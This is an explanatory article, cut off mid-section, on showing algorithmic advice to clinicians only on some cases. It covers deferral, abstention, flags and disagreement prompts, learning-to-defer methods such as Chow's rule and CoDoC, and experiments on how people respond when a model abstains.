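# Showing algorithmic advice only when the model is uncertain or disagrees with the professional

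## Four designs for showing advice on only some cases

Doctors, judges and other professionals increasingly use predictive models when deciding cases. A model might estimate how likely it is that an X-ray shows disease or that a defendant will fail to appear in court, and the professional then decides what to do. Most of these tools show their estimate on every case. Selective advice means showing the professional the model's output on only some cases. The rule that determines whether advice appears on a given case is called the trigger. The four main designs are deferral, abstention, flags and disagreement prompts. An example with one invented patient shows how they differ.

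### One X-ray under five arrangements

A man of 58 has had a cough for two months. His chest X-ray has a faint round shadow behind the left collarbone, which could be a small tumour or just a rib crossing a blood vessel. The hospital's model gives the film a score of 55 out of 100 for a lung nodule (a small round growth). The software turns that score into a yes or a no using a threshold, a cut-off chosen in advance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 50 when they tested a diagnostic model on hospital clinicians. With that threshold, the man's film counts as a yes by only 5 points.

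If the tool advises on every case, the radiologist sees the 55 however useful it is, and she makes the decision. This baseline has two versions. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, summarise an earlier taxonomy that separates "AI-first" assistance, where the human sees the prediction before making the final decision, from "AI-follow" assistance, where the human forms a judgment before seeing the prediction. Published descriptions often omit which version was used. Woolley and colleagues had two people and six language models sort 15 trial registrations, and AI-follow was among the categories on which their classifications agreed least.

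Under deferral, the model processes each film first, and some films never reach the radiologist. In the simplest version, the trigger compares the model's confidence with a cut-off. A score of 55 is close to even odds, so the film goes onto the radiologist's worklist. If the score were 3, the model would issue a normal report and nobody would look at the film. Learning to defer means training a model to make this choice, usually by weighing its own likely accuracy against the human's. In the standard form, the radiologist sees only the film, because the expert decides deferred cases without any assistance, as Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) point out in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*.

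A cautious form of deferral, in which the model clears normal films and nothing else, is already on the market. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that the company Oxipit holds a CE mark, the European clearance for medical devices, for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported that the Berlin company Vara has since obtained EU clearance to do the same with clearly normal mammograms. British hospitals could not use either product this way, because UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report.

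With abstention, the radiologist reads every film and signs every report, but the software hides any prediction whose estimated reliability falls below a cut-off. On the man's film, the line for "nodule" would show a message instead of the 55. Jabbour and colleagues used the words "the model defers to you". Scores for other conditions can stay visible, so she may see a confident "unlikely" for heart failure next to no score for the nodule. She decides about the nodule without the model's prediction, and she knows that one has been hidden.

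A flag is a mark that the model puts on selected films before the radiologist opens them. The trigger compares a film's score with a threshold and can't use her opinion, because she hasn't formed one yet. If the threshold is 50, the man's film arrives with a box around the shadow. If it is 60, the film is unflagged, and she can't tell it from one that scored 3. She decides the case the same way she decides flagged ones, but nothing on the screen directs her to the collarbone.

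A disagreement prompt comes after the radiologist has entered her report. She opens the film, sees no score and enters "no abnormality". The software then compares her report with the model's output. Because the model has detected a nodule, the software prompts her to look again behind the left collarbone. She can change the report or keep it. If she had reported a nodule herself, no prompt would have appeared.

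Two easier films make the contrast clearer. Suppose one scored 3 and the other 97, and the radiologist finds no nodule on either film if she reads it.

| Design | Film scored 3 | Film scored 55 | Film scored 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | She sees the score | She sees the score | She sees the score |
| Deferral | The model reports; she never sees the film | She decides with no score | The model reports, unless it may only clear normal films |
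| Abstention | She sees the score | She sees a message in place of the score | She sees the score |
| Flag, threshold 50 | No mark | Mark | Mark |
| Disagreement prompt, threshold 50 | Nothing | Prompt after her report | Prompt after her report |

Real systems combine these designs. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two thresholds. The model clears exams that score below the lower threshold, and the radiologist reads all the others without any marks from the model, with a warning as a backup for exams above the upper threshold. The trigger for showing advice can also require more than disagreement. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had people give their own estimate first, then showed them the algorithm's estimate only where a second model predicted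 that it would be more accurate than theirs.

### What "only when the model is uncertain" can mean

The phrase sounds like a single policy. It can name at least three, and they put quite different things in front of the professional.

Start with what uncertainty is in practice. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, compute it from the model's probability *p* that the condition is present:

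confidence = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

A probability of 0.55 gives a confidence of 0.10. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 both give 0.94 because they are equally far from 0.5, the first toward a no and the second toward a yes. Cases with confidence below a cut-off count as uncertain. The hospital sets the cut-off based on how many cases its staff can read and how much risk it will accept.

Under deferral, the radiologist reads only the films on which the model's confidence is low, and she gets no advice on them. Under abstention, she reads every film and sees the model's advice except when its confidence is low.

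The remaining policy is the reverse of abstention: it shows advice only when confidence is low. Strong and colleagues' "guided deferral" system, for example, uses a language model to look for disorders in written medical reports. It handles the confident cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to a clinician, together with its probability and its best reason for and against the diagnosis. In their sample output, for a spinal scan, the model put the chance of a narrowed nerve passage at 60%, which is a confidence of 0.2 by the formula above. The clinician therefore sees only advice that is weak by the model's own score.

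Strong and colleagues compare this design to consulting a colleague, who offers an interpretation and the reasoning behind it. People do consult colleagues about hard cases, and the model's reasons may be useful even when its numerical prediction is not. But a wrong suggestion may also do the most harm on hard cases, and it is not clear which effect is larger. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) use a trained router to send each chest X-ray question to the model alone, to an unaided expert, or to an expert who also sees the model's output. They chose this approach because, in their data, the output helped radiologists on some findings and not on others.

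The terms used in the literature can be confusing. Jabbour and colleagues treat "AI deferral" as another name for selective prediction, their term for abstention, although their clinicians decided every case. A reader can sort most studies by what happens when the model is confident. The design is deferral if no human decides those cases, and abstention if a human decides them with the prediction in view.

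### How the numbers go wrong

Every trigger based on a confidence score is affected by any faults in that score. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the disease is present. For example, about 70 in 100 of the films it scores at 70 should have a nodule. A model can be good at telling diseased films from healthy ones and still be badly calibrated. If it is overconfident, its scores cluster near 0 and 100, and a trigger based on uncertainty will fail to show advice on films where it should. Strong and colleagues point out that the usual measure of calibration error averages over all cases, so when most patients are healthy, it can be low even if the scores for sick patients are far off.

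The model can pass a diseased film as normal (a false negative) or mark a normal film as diseased (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that it catches, and specificity is the share of normal films that it correctly leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which developers tuned models for unsupervised reporting to sensitivities above 99%, which left specificity between 28% and 67%. At those settings, between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal films still go to a human.

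The probability that a case marked by the model has the disease depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have it. For chest X-rays, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, cite figures from 1% to 20%. Their review includes a study by AlJasmi and colleagues of 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where about 1.5% of the films were abnormal. The software caught 96.2% of the abnormal films and correctly cleared 72.5% of the normal ones. By the review's counts, it marked about 373,000 films as abnormal, but only about 19,000 of them, or one in twenty, were. In a clinic where 20% of films are abnormal, nearly half of the marks would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

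The professional's errors matter as much as the model's. Automation bias means following a wrong output, or missing something because the tool did not point to it. Suppose the shadow on the man's film is a tumour and the model scores it at 20. A radiologist who noticed the shadow but dismisses it because of the score has made the first error. A radiologist who relies on flags, sees none and skims past the collarbone has made the second. Abstention can prevent only the first, by removing the output that might mislead her. Flags make the second more likely. Disagreement prompts ought to protect her first reading from both, because she reads the film before any output appears, but she may read less carefully if she knows that a check will follow.

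### Why hold advice back

Professionals who see advice on every case can always ignore it, but people are not very good at knowing when to. Noti and Chen reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which lay participants estimated defendants' risk of violating the terms of their release. They found that seeing the algorithm's estimate worsened about a third of the predictions that had initially been better than the algorithm's.

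The other reason is that people stop paying attention to frequent warnings. In the visa example, a reader who learns that nineteen marks in twenty are false might reasonably discount the twentieth. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on clinical software in which large volumes of recommendations produced "alert fatigue" and much lower acceptance. In the paper's own online experiment on personal finance decisions, participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted less advice as the session went on, even though all of it was appropriate. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says that detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are real.

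These two reasons favour different triggers. Abstention addresses the worry that advice spoils good judgments, because it removes the advice likely to be wrong. If the worry is fatigue, disagreement prompts fit better, since they remove advice the professional does not need, including correct advice that she already agrees with. Deferral is also meant to save labour. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, and only deferral takes whole films off the worklist.

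Whether these designs work depends on how professionals respond to occasional advice, and three questions about that are still open. The first is whether a radiologist pays less attention to films that appear without advice. The second is how occasional advice affects overruling, which means keeping or making a decision against the model's advice after seeing it. A prompt that comes twice a week may be harder to dismiss than one that comes every ten minutes, which helps only when the prompt is right. The third is what happens to decision ownership, the professional's sense that a decision was hers to make and is hers to answer for. It is unclear how much of that sense remains when she changes a report because a message prompted her to look again, or when the model cleared the film and she never saw it. This last question has the least evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review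 of 140 empirical studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

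## How a model chooses which cases to hand to the professional

Deferral needs a rule for dividing cases between the model and the professional. The oldest rules use only the model's confidence. Later ones also use an estimate of how well the professional would do on the same case, and some of the newest include how many cases she has already read that day.

### Chow's rule and the confidence band

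In 1957 C. K. Chow studied when a machine that recognises printed characters should decline to answer. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty, *c*, for declining, on a scale where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty for giving that answer is 0.3, while the penalty for declining is *c*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, that chance must be above 80%.

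For a yes-or-no question, this produces two cutoffs with a band of scores between them. The model reports a nodule if the probability is above 0.8, reports none if it is below 0.2, and hands over every case in the band. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe this as using two thresholds instead of the usual one, and note that a developer can fit them to an existing model. The film of the man with the faint shadow behind his collarbone scored 55 out of 100, well inside the band, so the model hands it over.

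The band can be asymmetrical. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed tumour as 10 and a handover as 0.5. Clearing a film with probability *p* of a nodule then has an average loss of 10 × *p*, which is less than the 0.5 for a handover only if *p* is below 0.05. Reporting a nodule has an average loss of 1 − *p*, which is less than 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.5. The band now runs from 0.05 to 0.5. The man's film is just above it, so the model would report his nodule without handing the film over.

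Hospitals rarely know what *c* should be, but they know how many films their staff can read. They can instead cap the share of cases that the model hands over and choose the thresholds that give the best accuracy under that cap. If the radiologist has time for 30 films in 100, and all errors count equally, the simplest method is to give her the 30 with scores closest to 50.

### Why low confidence is not enough

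Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case the model hands over, even though the person taking over will be better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind that lacks the usual dark pigment. A confidence band sends those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the patients would have been better off with the model's uncertain prediction. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over those cases even when it is fairly confident.

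The same reasoning applies to bias. A model that is uncertain about one group of defendants will keep sending their cases to the judge, even if the judge is inaccurate or prejudiced about that group.

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, a small change to Chow's older method. Chow's method applies a constant penalty whenever the model hands over a case, while learning to defer applies a penalty equal to the loss from the human's decision on that case. They prove that the two methods are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case.

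### The loss and the rule that minimises it

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, the loss for learning to defer on a single case is:

- if the model decides: 1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0
- if the model hands over: *c*, plus 1 if the professional is wrong

Here *c* represents only the value of the professional's time. Setting it at 0.05 means the hospital would accept one extra error to save 20 readings.

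The best rule follows from comparing the two averages. If the model decides, the expected loss is 1 minus its chance of being right. If the professional decides, it is 1 minus her chance of being right, plus *c*. Handing over is cheaper when

professional's chance of being right − *c* > model's chance of being right

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version without the consultation cost *c* and note that it is easy to add. The professional may have information that isn't in the model's input, such as what the patient told her. Her chance of being right is therefore an average over all cases with the same input.

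Three invented films show how the rule differs from a band between 0.2 and 0.8. The first is the man's. The second, taken at a patient's bedside, is blurred and hard for everyone to read. The third shows what looks like an old scar, which the radiologist can usually confirm or rule out by checking the patient's earlier films. The cost *c* is 0.05.

| Film | Model right | Radiologist right | Radiologist minus *c* | Optimal rule | Confidence band |
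|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Hand over | Hand over |
| Blurred bedside film | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | Model decides | Hand over |
| Probable old scar | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Hand over | Model decides |

The two rules disagree on two of the three films. Each rule's total is its expected errors plus *c*, the allowance for the radiologist's time, for every film she reads. The total is 0.77 for the optimal rule and 0.87 for the band. It would be 0.95 if the model decided all three films and 0.84 if the radiologist read all three. In this example, then, the band is better than using the model alone but worse than using the radiologist alone. The result also depends on *c*. If *c* were 0.10, the model would decide the film with the scar itself.

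### How to train a model to follow the rule

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the model has to learn them from past cases for which both the truth and the human's answer are on record. It can't do that by minimising the loss above directly. Training a neural network means making tiny adjustments to its internal numbers and keeping those that reduce the loss. A tiny adjustment almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the number of errors usually stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments help. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is low when the real loss is low.

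Madras and colleagues made the loss smooth by having the model hand over each case with some probability, π, and by replacing the count of errors with a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. The loss on each case is (1 − π) times the model's loss plus π times the human's. If the human did better than the model on a training case, raising π lowers the loss, so training raises π for similar cases. Once trained, the model hands over any case with π above 0.5. They tested this on partly synthetic data with three simulated decision-makers (an accurate one with extra information, a heavily biased one and an inconsistent one) and found that it improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system.

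Mozannar and Sontag pointed out a weakness: minimising that loss does not necessarily lead to the optimal rule. Their own surrogate comes with a proof that it does, given enough data and a flexible enough model, a property called consistency. The trick is to treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. For the nodule question, the network scores three options ("nodule", "no nodule" and "hand over") and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss on each training film is then:

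−log(share of the true answer) − log(share of "hand over"), with the second term included only if the human was right

If the radiologist got the film wrong, only the first term remains, and the model trains on the film as an ordinary classifier would. If she got it right, the loss favors a larger share for both the true answer and handing over. Over many similar films, each share settles in proportion to how often its option would have been right.

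On films like the man's, "nodule" is right 55% of the time, "no nodule" 45% and the radiologist 75%. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives shares of 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43. The third share, for "hand over", is the largest, so the model hands the film to the radiologist. On the blurred film the shares are 0.38, 0.25 and 0.37. "Nodule" has the largest share, so the model keeps the film. The optimal rule makes the same decisions when *c* is zero.

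A simpler method would be to train the diagnostic model on its own, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail, using an example with two groups of patients, a model that can only separate healthy from ill with a straight line, and an expert who is always right about the larger group. Trained alone, the model fits one line to all the patients and separates neither group well. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group properly because the expert will handle the larger one. The advantage of joint training shrinks as models become more flexible, since a more flexible model may be able to fit both groups.

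### CoDoC, an early medical test

Joint training requires access to the diagnostic model's internals, but hospitals usually buy a finished product that regulators do not allow them to alter. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system built for that situation. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

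CoDoC learns from past cases, using the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It doesn't use the images. For each possible score, it estimates whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right, with a setting for how to weigh missed disease against false alarms. It then hands over cases with scores where the clinician has the advantage. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the model usually decides at very low and very high scores, and the clinician decides in between.

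The result resembles an ordinary confidence band, except that the clinician's record determines its edges. Leibig and colleagues had earlier searched for the pair of thresholds that performed best on past data. When the data contain few cancers, many pairs tie for best, and some work badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimates first, which leaves a single answer. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, and CoDoC did better on a small one.

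The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months, at two English screening centres. British screening uses double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues used the historical decisions to calculate what would have happened if the model had decided some cases and double reading had decided the rest.

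| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The sensitivities look low partly because the cancers include those that doctors found years after the mammogram.

When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC matched double reading at detecting cancers and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply a fall of about a fifth. The other setting found more cancers but raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women, an increase of about a quarter. The paper still counts that specificity as "non-inferior" because its statistical test used a margin of 5 percentage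 points.

In a US dataset with a different company's model, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% without changing sensitivity, and it halved the number of readings. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by 3 points. In the British data, CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it hadn't trained on.

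The team also tested five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using films from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC improved the specificity of three products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but required one human reading for every three or four patients. The most informative result is that it did not improve the two best products. To find out whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and letting it choose up to ten separate bands, but there was still almost no gain. The radiologist was not reliably better than those two products at any score, so no rule based on the score alone could have found cases worth handing over.

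That limit applies to every confidence band. Two films that score 55 get the same treatment, even if one shows something radiologists recognise at once and the other something they usually miss. A rule that also uses the image, like the methods of Madras and of Mozannar, can separate them, but it needs more data and more access.

All of this was a replay of past decisions. Dvijotham and Cemgil called the research "purely theoretical" and said it had not taken place in real clinical settings.

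Later projects have extended the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which cites CoDoC, describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring.

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) comes closer to practice. The study was observational, but it fixed the thresholds in advance and then followed new cases at three centres as they arrived. For biopsies taken before surgery, the model excluded 76.9% of high-confidence negatives from review, with a negative predictive value of 0.953, so about one in 21 of the negative results was wrong. That is a high error rate for cases that no pathologist would review,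 although the paper describes the exclusion as safe.

### Several experts, limited time and few labels

With several experts, the rule changes very little. Each expert gets an "ask this person" option with its own penalty, and the case goes to the option with the lowest expected loss. The practical difficulty is that experts come and go. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a changing pool. Its system learns only whether the expert it asked was right, so it has to pick an option at random now and then. Otherwise it might never learn that an expert it rarely asks is good.

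Dang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their method can fall behind the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. In the general case, the total shortfall grows no faster than the number of cases to the power 2/3. The limit on the average shortfall per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The proof relies on several assumptions, including a simple linear model.

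Limited time changes which cases are worth handing over. Ignoring *c*, the radiologist's advantage over the model was 0.20 on the faint shadow, 0.08 on the old scar and −0.02 on the blurred film. If she has time for only one, it should be the shadow. A cap of one case therefore has the same effect as raising *c* to any value between 0.08 and 0.20. A simple cap doesn't account for queues. Handing her a film causes more delay when she already has forty waiting than when she is free, and Dang and colleagues point to separate work by Lykouris and Weng on such delays.

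Better estimates of uncertainty can also save professionals time. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared learning to defer with and without added information about the model's uncertainty. On chest X-rays with possible fluid around the lungs, both versions reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, but the version with uncertainty information handed over 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the version without it.

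All these methods need records of the human's decisions on cases where the correct answer was later established. Most hospitals have few of these for any one doctor. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling many people's decisions, reasoning that people tend to make similar mistakes. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to learn an individual expert's habits from as few as 20 labelled answers. Their system predicts which other images the expert would get right and uses these predictions in place of real answers to train the deferral model. As the number of labelled examples grew, accuracy quickly approached what real answers would have given.

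Their experts were artificial, though. In the tests with ten kinds of picture, each expert was always right on eight kinds and always wrong on the other two. Twenty examples may well be enough to learn such a simple pattern. A radiologist's mistakes probably depend on the patient's build, the quality of the film and what she read just before, and 20 films are unlikely to be enough to learn all that.

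### Experts who tire or change

The professional's chance of being right depends not only on the case, as assumed so far, but also on when she sees it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a drop of 11 points, which is larger than most of the gains that CoDoC achieved.

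*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats tiredness as a result of deferral. In its simulation, each case sent to the human adds one to her workload. Her accuracy rises briefly as she warms up, then falls slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. The simple rule no longer works, because the case she takes now makes her slightly worse at all the later ones. A system that plans ahead may handle a mildly difficult case itself so that she is still fresh for a very difficult one.

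The FALCON method learns such a plan by trial and error over simulated sessions of 100 or 200 cases. The professional's workload has an upper and a lower limit, and during training a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside them. This means nobody has to choose by hand how heavily to weigh the professional's time.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work, from all-human to all-model. On a standard set of everyday photographs, with an expert whose accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases, FALCON scored 72.4 and the best older method 67.4. The gap was less than one point with an expert who barely tired, and about one point on slides of colon tissue, where the simulated experts declined less steeply. So planning for fatigue helps mainly when the expert's accuracy falls sharply.

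Mou and colleagues assume that the professional's accuracy changes over time, but make no assumption about why. Their rule is the one from the table, except that the professional's chance of being right can vary during a session. The system estimates that chance from the case's position in the session and whether her recent answers were correct. In a simulation with chest X-rays, based on how trainee radiologists' performance varies over a working week, this raised the system's average AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones) from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers exaggerated the variation to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

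They also tested their method on recorded answers from three real people labelling photographs, all of whom had become less accurate as they went on. Accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. In the simulated version of the same task, removing all feedback on the person's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. If that holds for radiologists, a hospital could get most of the gain by tracking how long each doctor has been working, without keeping a record of their mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that such records could be used to monitor staff.

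Feedback on a professional's results matters more when she departs from her usual pattern, but that is also when the system may stop receiving it, because it gets her results only on the cases it hands over. If it classifies her as tired and stops sending her films, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

### The assumption that the professional stays the same

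In nearly all of these results, researchers take the answer that a person gave, or that a simulated person would give, when judging a case alone, and use it wherever the model hands the case over. This assumes that people would judge a case the same way if they knew the model had handed it over. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that they assumed clinicians and the model interpret each case independently. A clinician might look harder at a film because it was difficult for the model, or take the handover as a hint that the film shows something abnormal. Researchers have begun to test for such effects by telling people that a model has abstained.

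The mix of films the radiologist reads changes too, even if nobody tells her why a film was sent to her. Suppose that 20 films in 1,000 show a nodule, and the model clears 700 films, mistakenly including one with a nodule. She reads the other 300, of which 19 show a nodule, so the proportion with a nodule rises from one in 50 to about one in 16. If the model also reports the obvious nodules itself, she is left with blurred films and ambiguous shadows.

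The historical readings used in a study like CoDoC come from professionals who read every case. The easy cases between the hard ones gave them some rest and regularly reminded them what normal looks like. It is unknown whether they would be as accurate if they read only hard cases. The fatigue models can't be used to find out, because Zhang and colleagues assume that easy and hard cases are equally tiring. If hard cases are more tiring, reading 300 of them may exhaust a professional far more than reading 300 ordinary films, and she will save less time than the drop in the number of readings suggests.

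## What people do when told that the model has abstained

Two experiments tested whether people judge a case differently when they know that a model has abstained on it. Members of the public looking for animals in photographs were more accurate when told that the model had abstained. Hospital clinicians who were told that the model had made no prediction avoided some of the harm that wrong predictions cause, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without a model.

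### Lay participants looking for animals

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied deferral using pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these pictures are empty because wind or heat set off the camera, and animals that are far away or camouflaged are easy to miss. The model sorted pictures into "animal" and "no animal" and handed over those with scores inside a confidence band, just under 1% of the total. It was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept, but its best guess was right on only 57.7% of the harder ones it handed over.

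The researchers recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged 80 pictures, all from the handed-over group, though nobody told them so. Half the pictures contained an animal, and the researchers balanced the set so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 pictures with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both, and 20 with neither.

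| Message with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| "AI model predicts no animal present" (or the opposite) | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" (or the opposite) | about 59% |

Guessing would score 50%. Bondi and colleagues report the first two figures, and the other two can be calculated from their averages. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their scores by 3 points on average, and showing them its prediction lowered their scores by 2.4. The two effects were roughly independent, so people who got both messages scored about the same as people who got neither.

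The predictions did harm because the pictures the model got wrong were also harder for people. Without any message, participants agreed with the model on about 70% of the pictures it got right, so a correct prediction could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 45% of the pictures it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more people. When shown without the deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Practice may have made this worse, since the model was right on nine of the ten practice pictures but only half of the real ones. Designs like Strong and colleagues' guided deferral, which hands over a case together with the model's weak prediction, may carry the same risk, although that system also gives reasons, which these participants did not get.

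Bondi and colleagues believe the bare deferral message helped because participants took it as a sign that the picture was difficult, and so concentrated harder. That is plausible, but they did not time participants, and they suggest that future studies should.

Each participant saw the four kinds of message mixed together, so people may have assumed that the model had found a picture easy when there was no mention of deferral. If they hurried through those pictures, part of the 3.5-point gap comes from carelessness on them rather than extra care on the deferred ones. Reduced attention where no warning appears is also a problem for flags. Alternatively, the deferral message may have made people more willing to answer "animal", which would raise accuracy if they had been answering "no animal" too often. Giving one group the message on all 80 pictures and another group no messages would help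 to distinguish these explanations.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other data, other uses or more expert people. They asked two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures to take the same survey. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but two people are a very small sample.

### Clinicians with one prediction missing

In the animal task, the model makes a single prediction and either shows it or doesn't. Much medical software is multilabel, meaning that it makes several separate predictions about one patient, so it can withhold one and show the others. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested what clinicians do when they see only some of the predictions. The study was first posted in August 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

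The patients had acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of these, or none. The model scored each cause from 0 to 100. Clinicians rated how likely each cause was, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Jabbour and colleagues counted antibiotics as correct if the patient had pneumonia, diuretics if the patient had heart failure, and steroids if the patient had COPD.

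The 259 participants worked in nine US states. About seven in ten were attending physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each read nine written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the words "the model defers to you" in place of certain predictions.

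The researchers, rather than an algorithm, chose which predictions to withhold. From the model's 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, they picked 28 that were nearly all wrong. They did this to study how clinicians respond to a withheld prediction separately from how well an abstention rule works. The results below cover only those 28, so the middle column shows the effect of wrong advice.

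| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Missed treatments rose from 31% with no AI to 42%, a statistically significant increase, while the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not significant. Results were better for diagnosis, which the team had chosen in advance as its main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance.

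Withholding the bad predictions did not discourage clinicians from using the rest. For the 107 predictions the software still showed, most of which were right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the software withheld the bad ones.

Prior experience with AI may matter. Among the 78 clinicians who had used AI tools in practice, treatment accuracy was 61% both without AI and with predictions withheld, and missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. Among the 181 who hadn't, accuracy fell from 64% to 55% and missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. Clinicians may learn how to interpret a withheld prediction by using these tools, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically. The experienced group was also small, so its rate of missed treatments with predictions withheld could plausibly be anywhere from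 24% to 52%. It was older too, and included fewer physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Longer medical training gave no obvious protection, since physicians missed 43% of needed treatments when predictions were withheld, compared with 41% for physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

### Why a gap might count as a "no"

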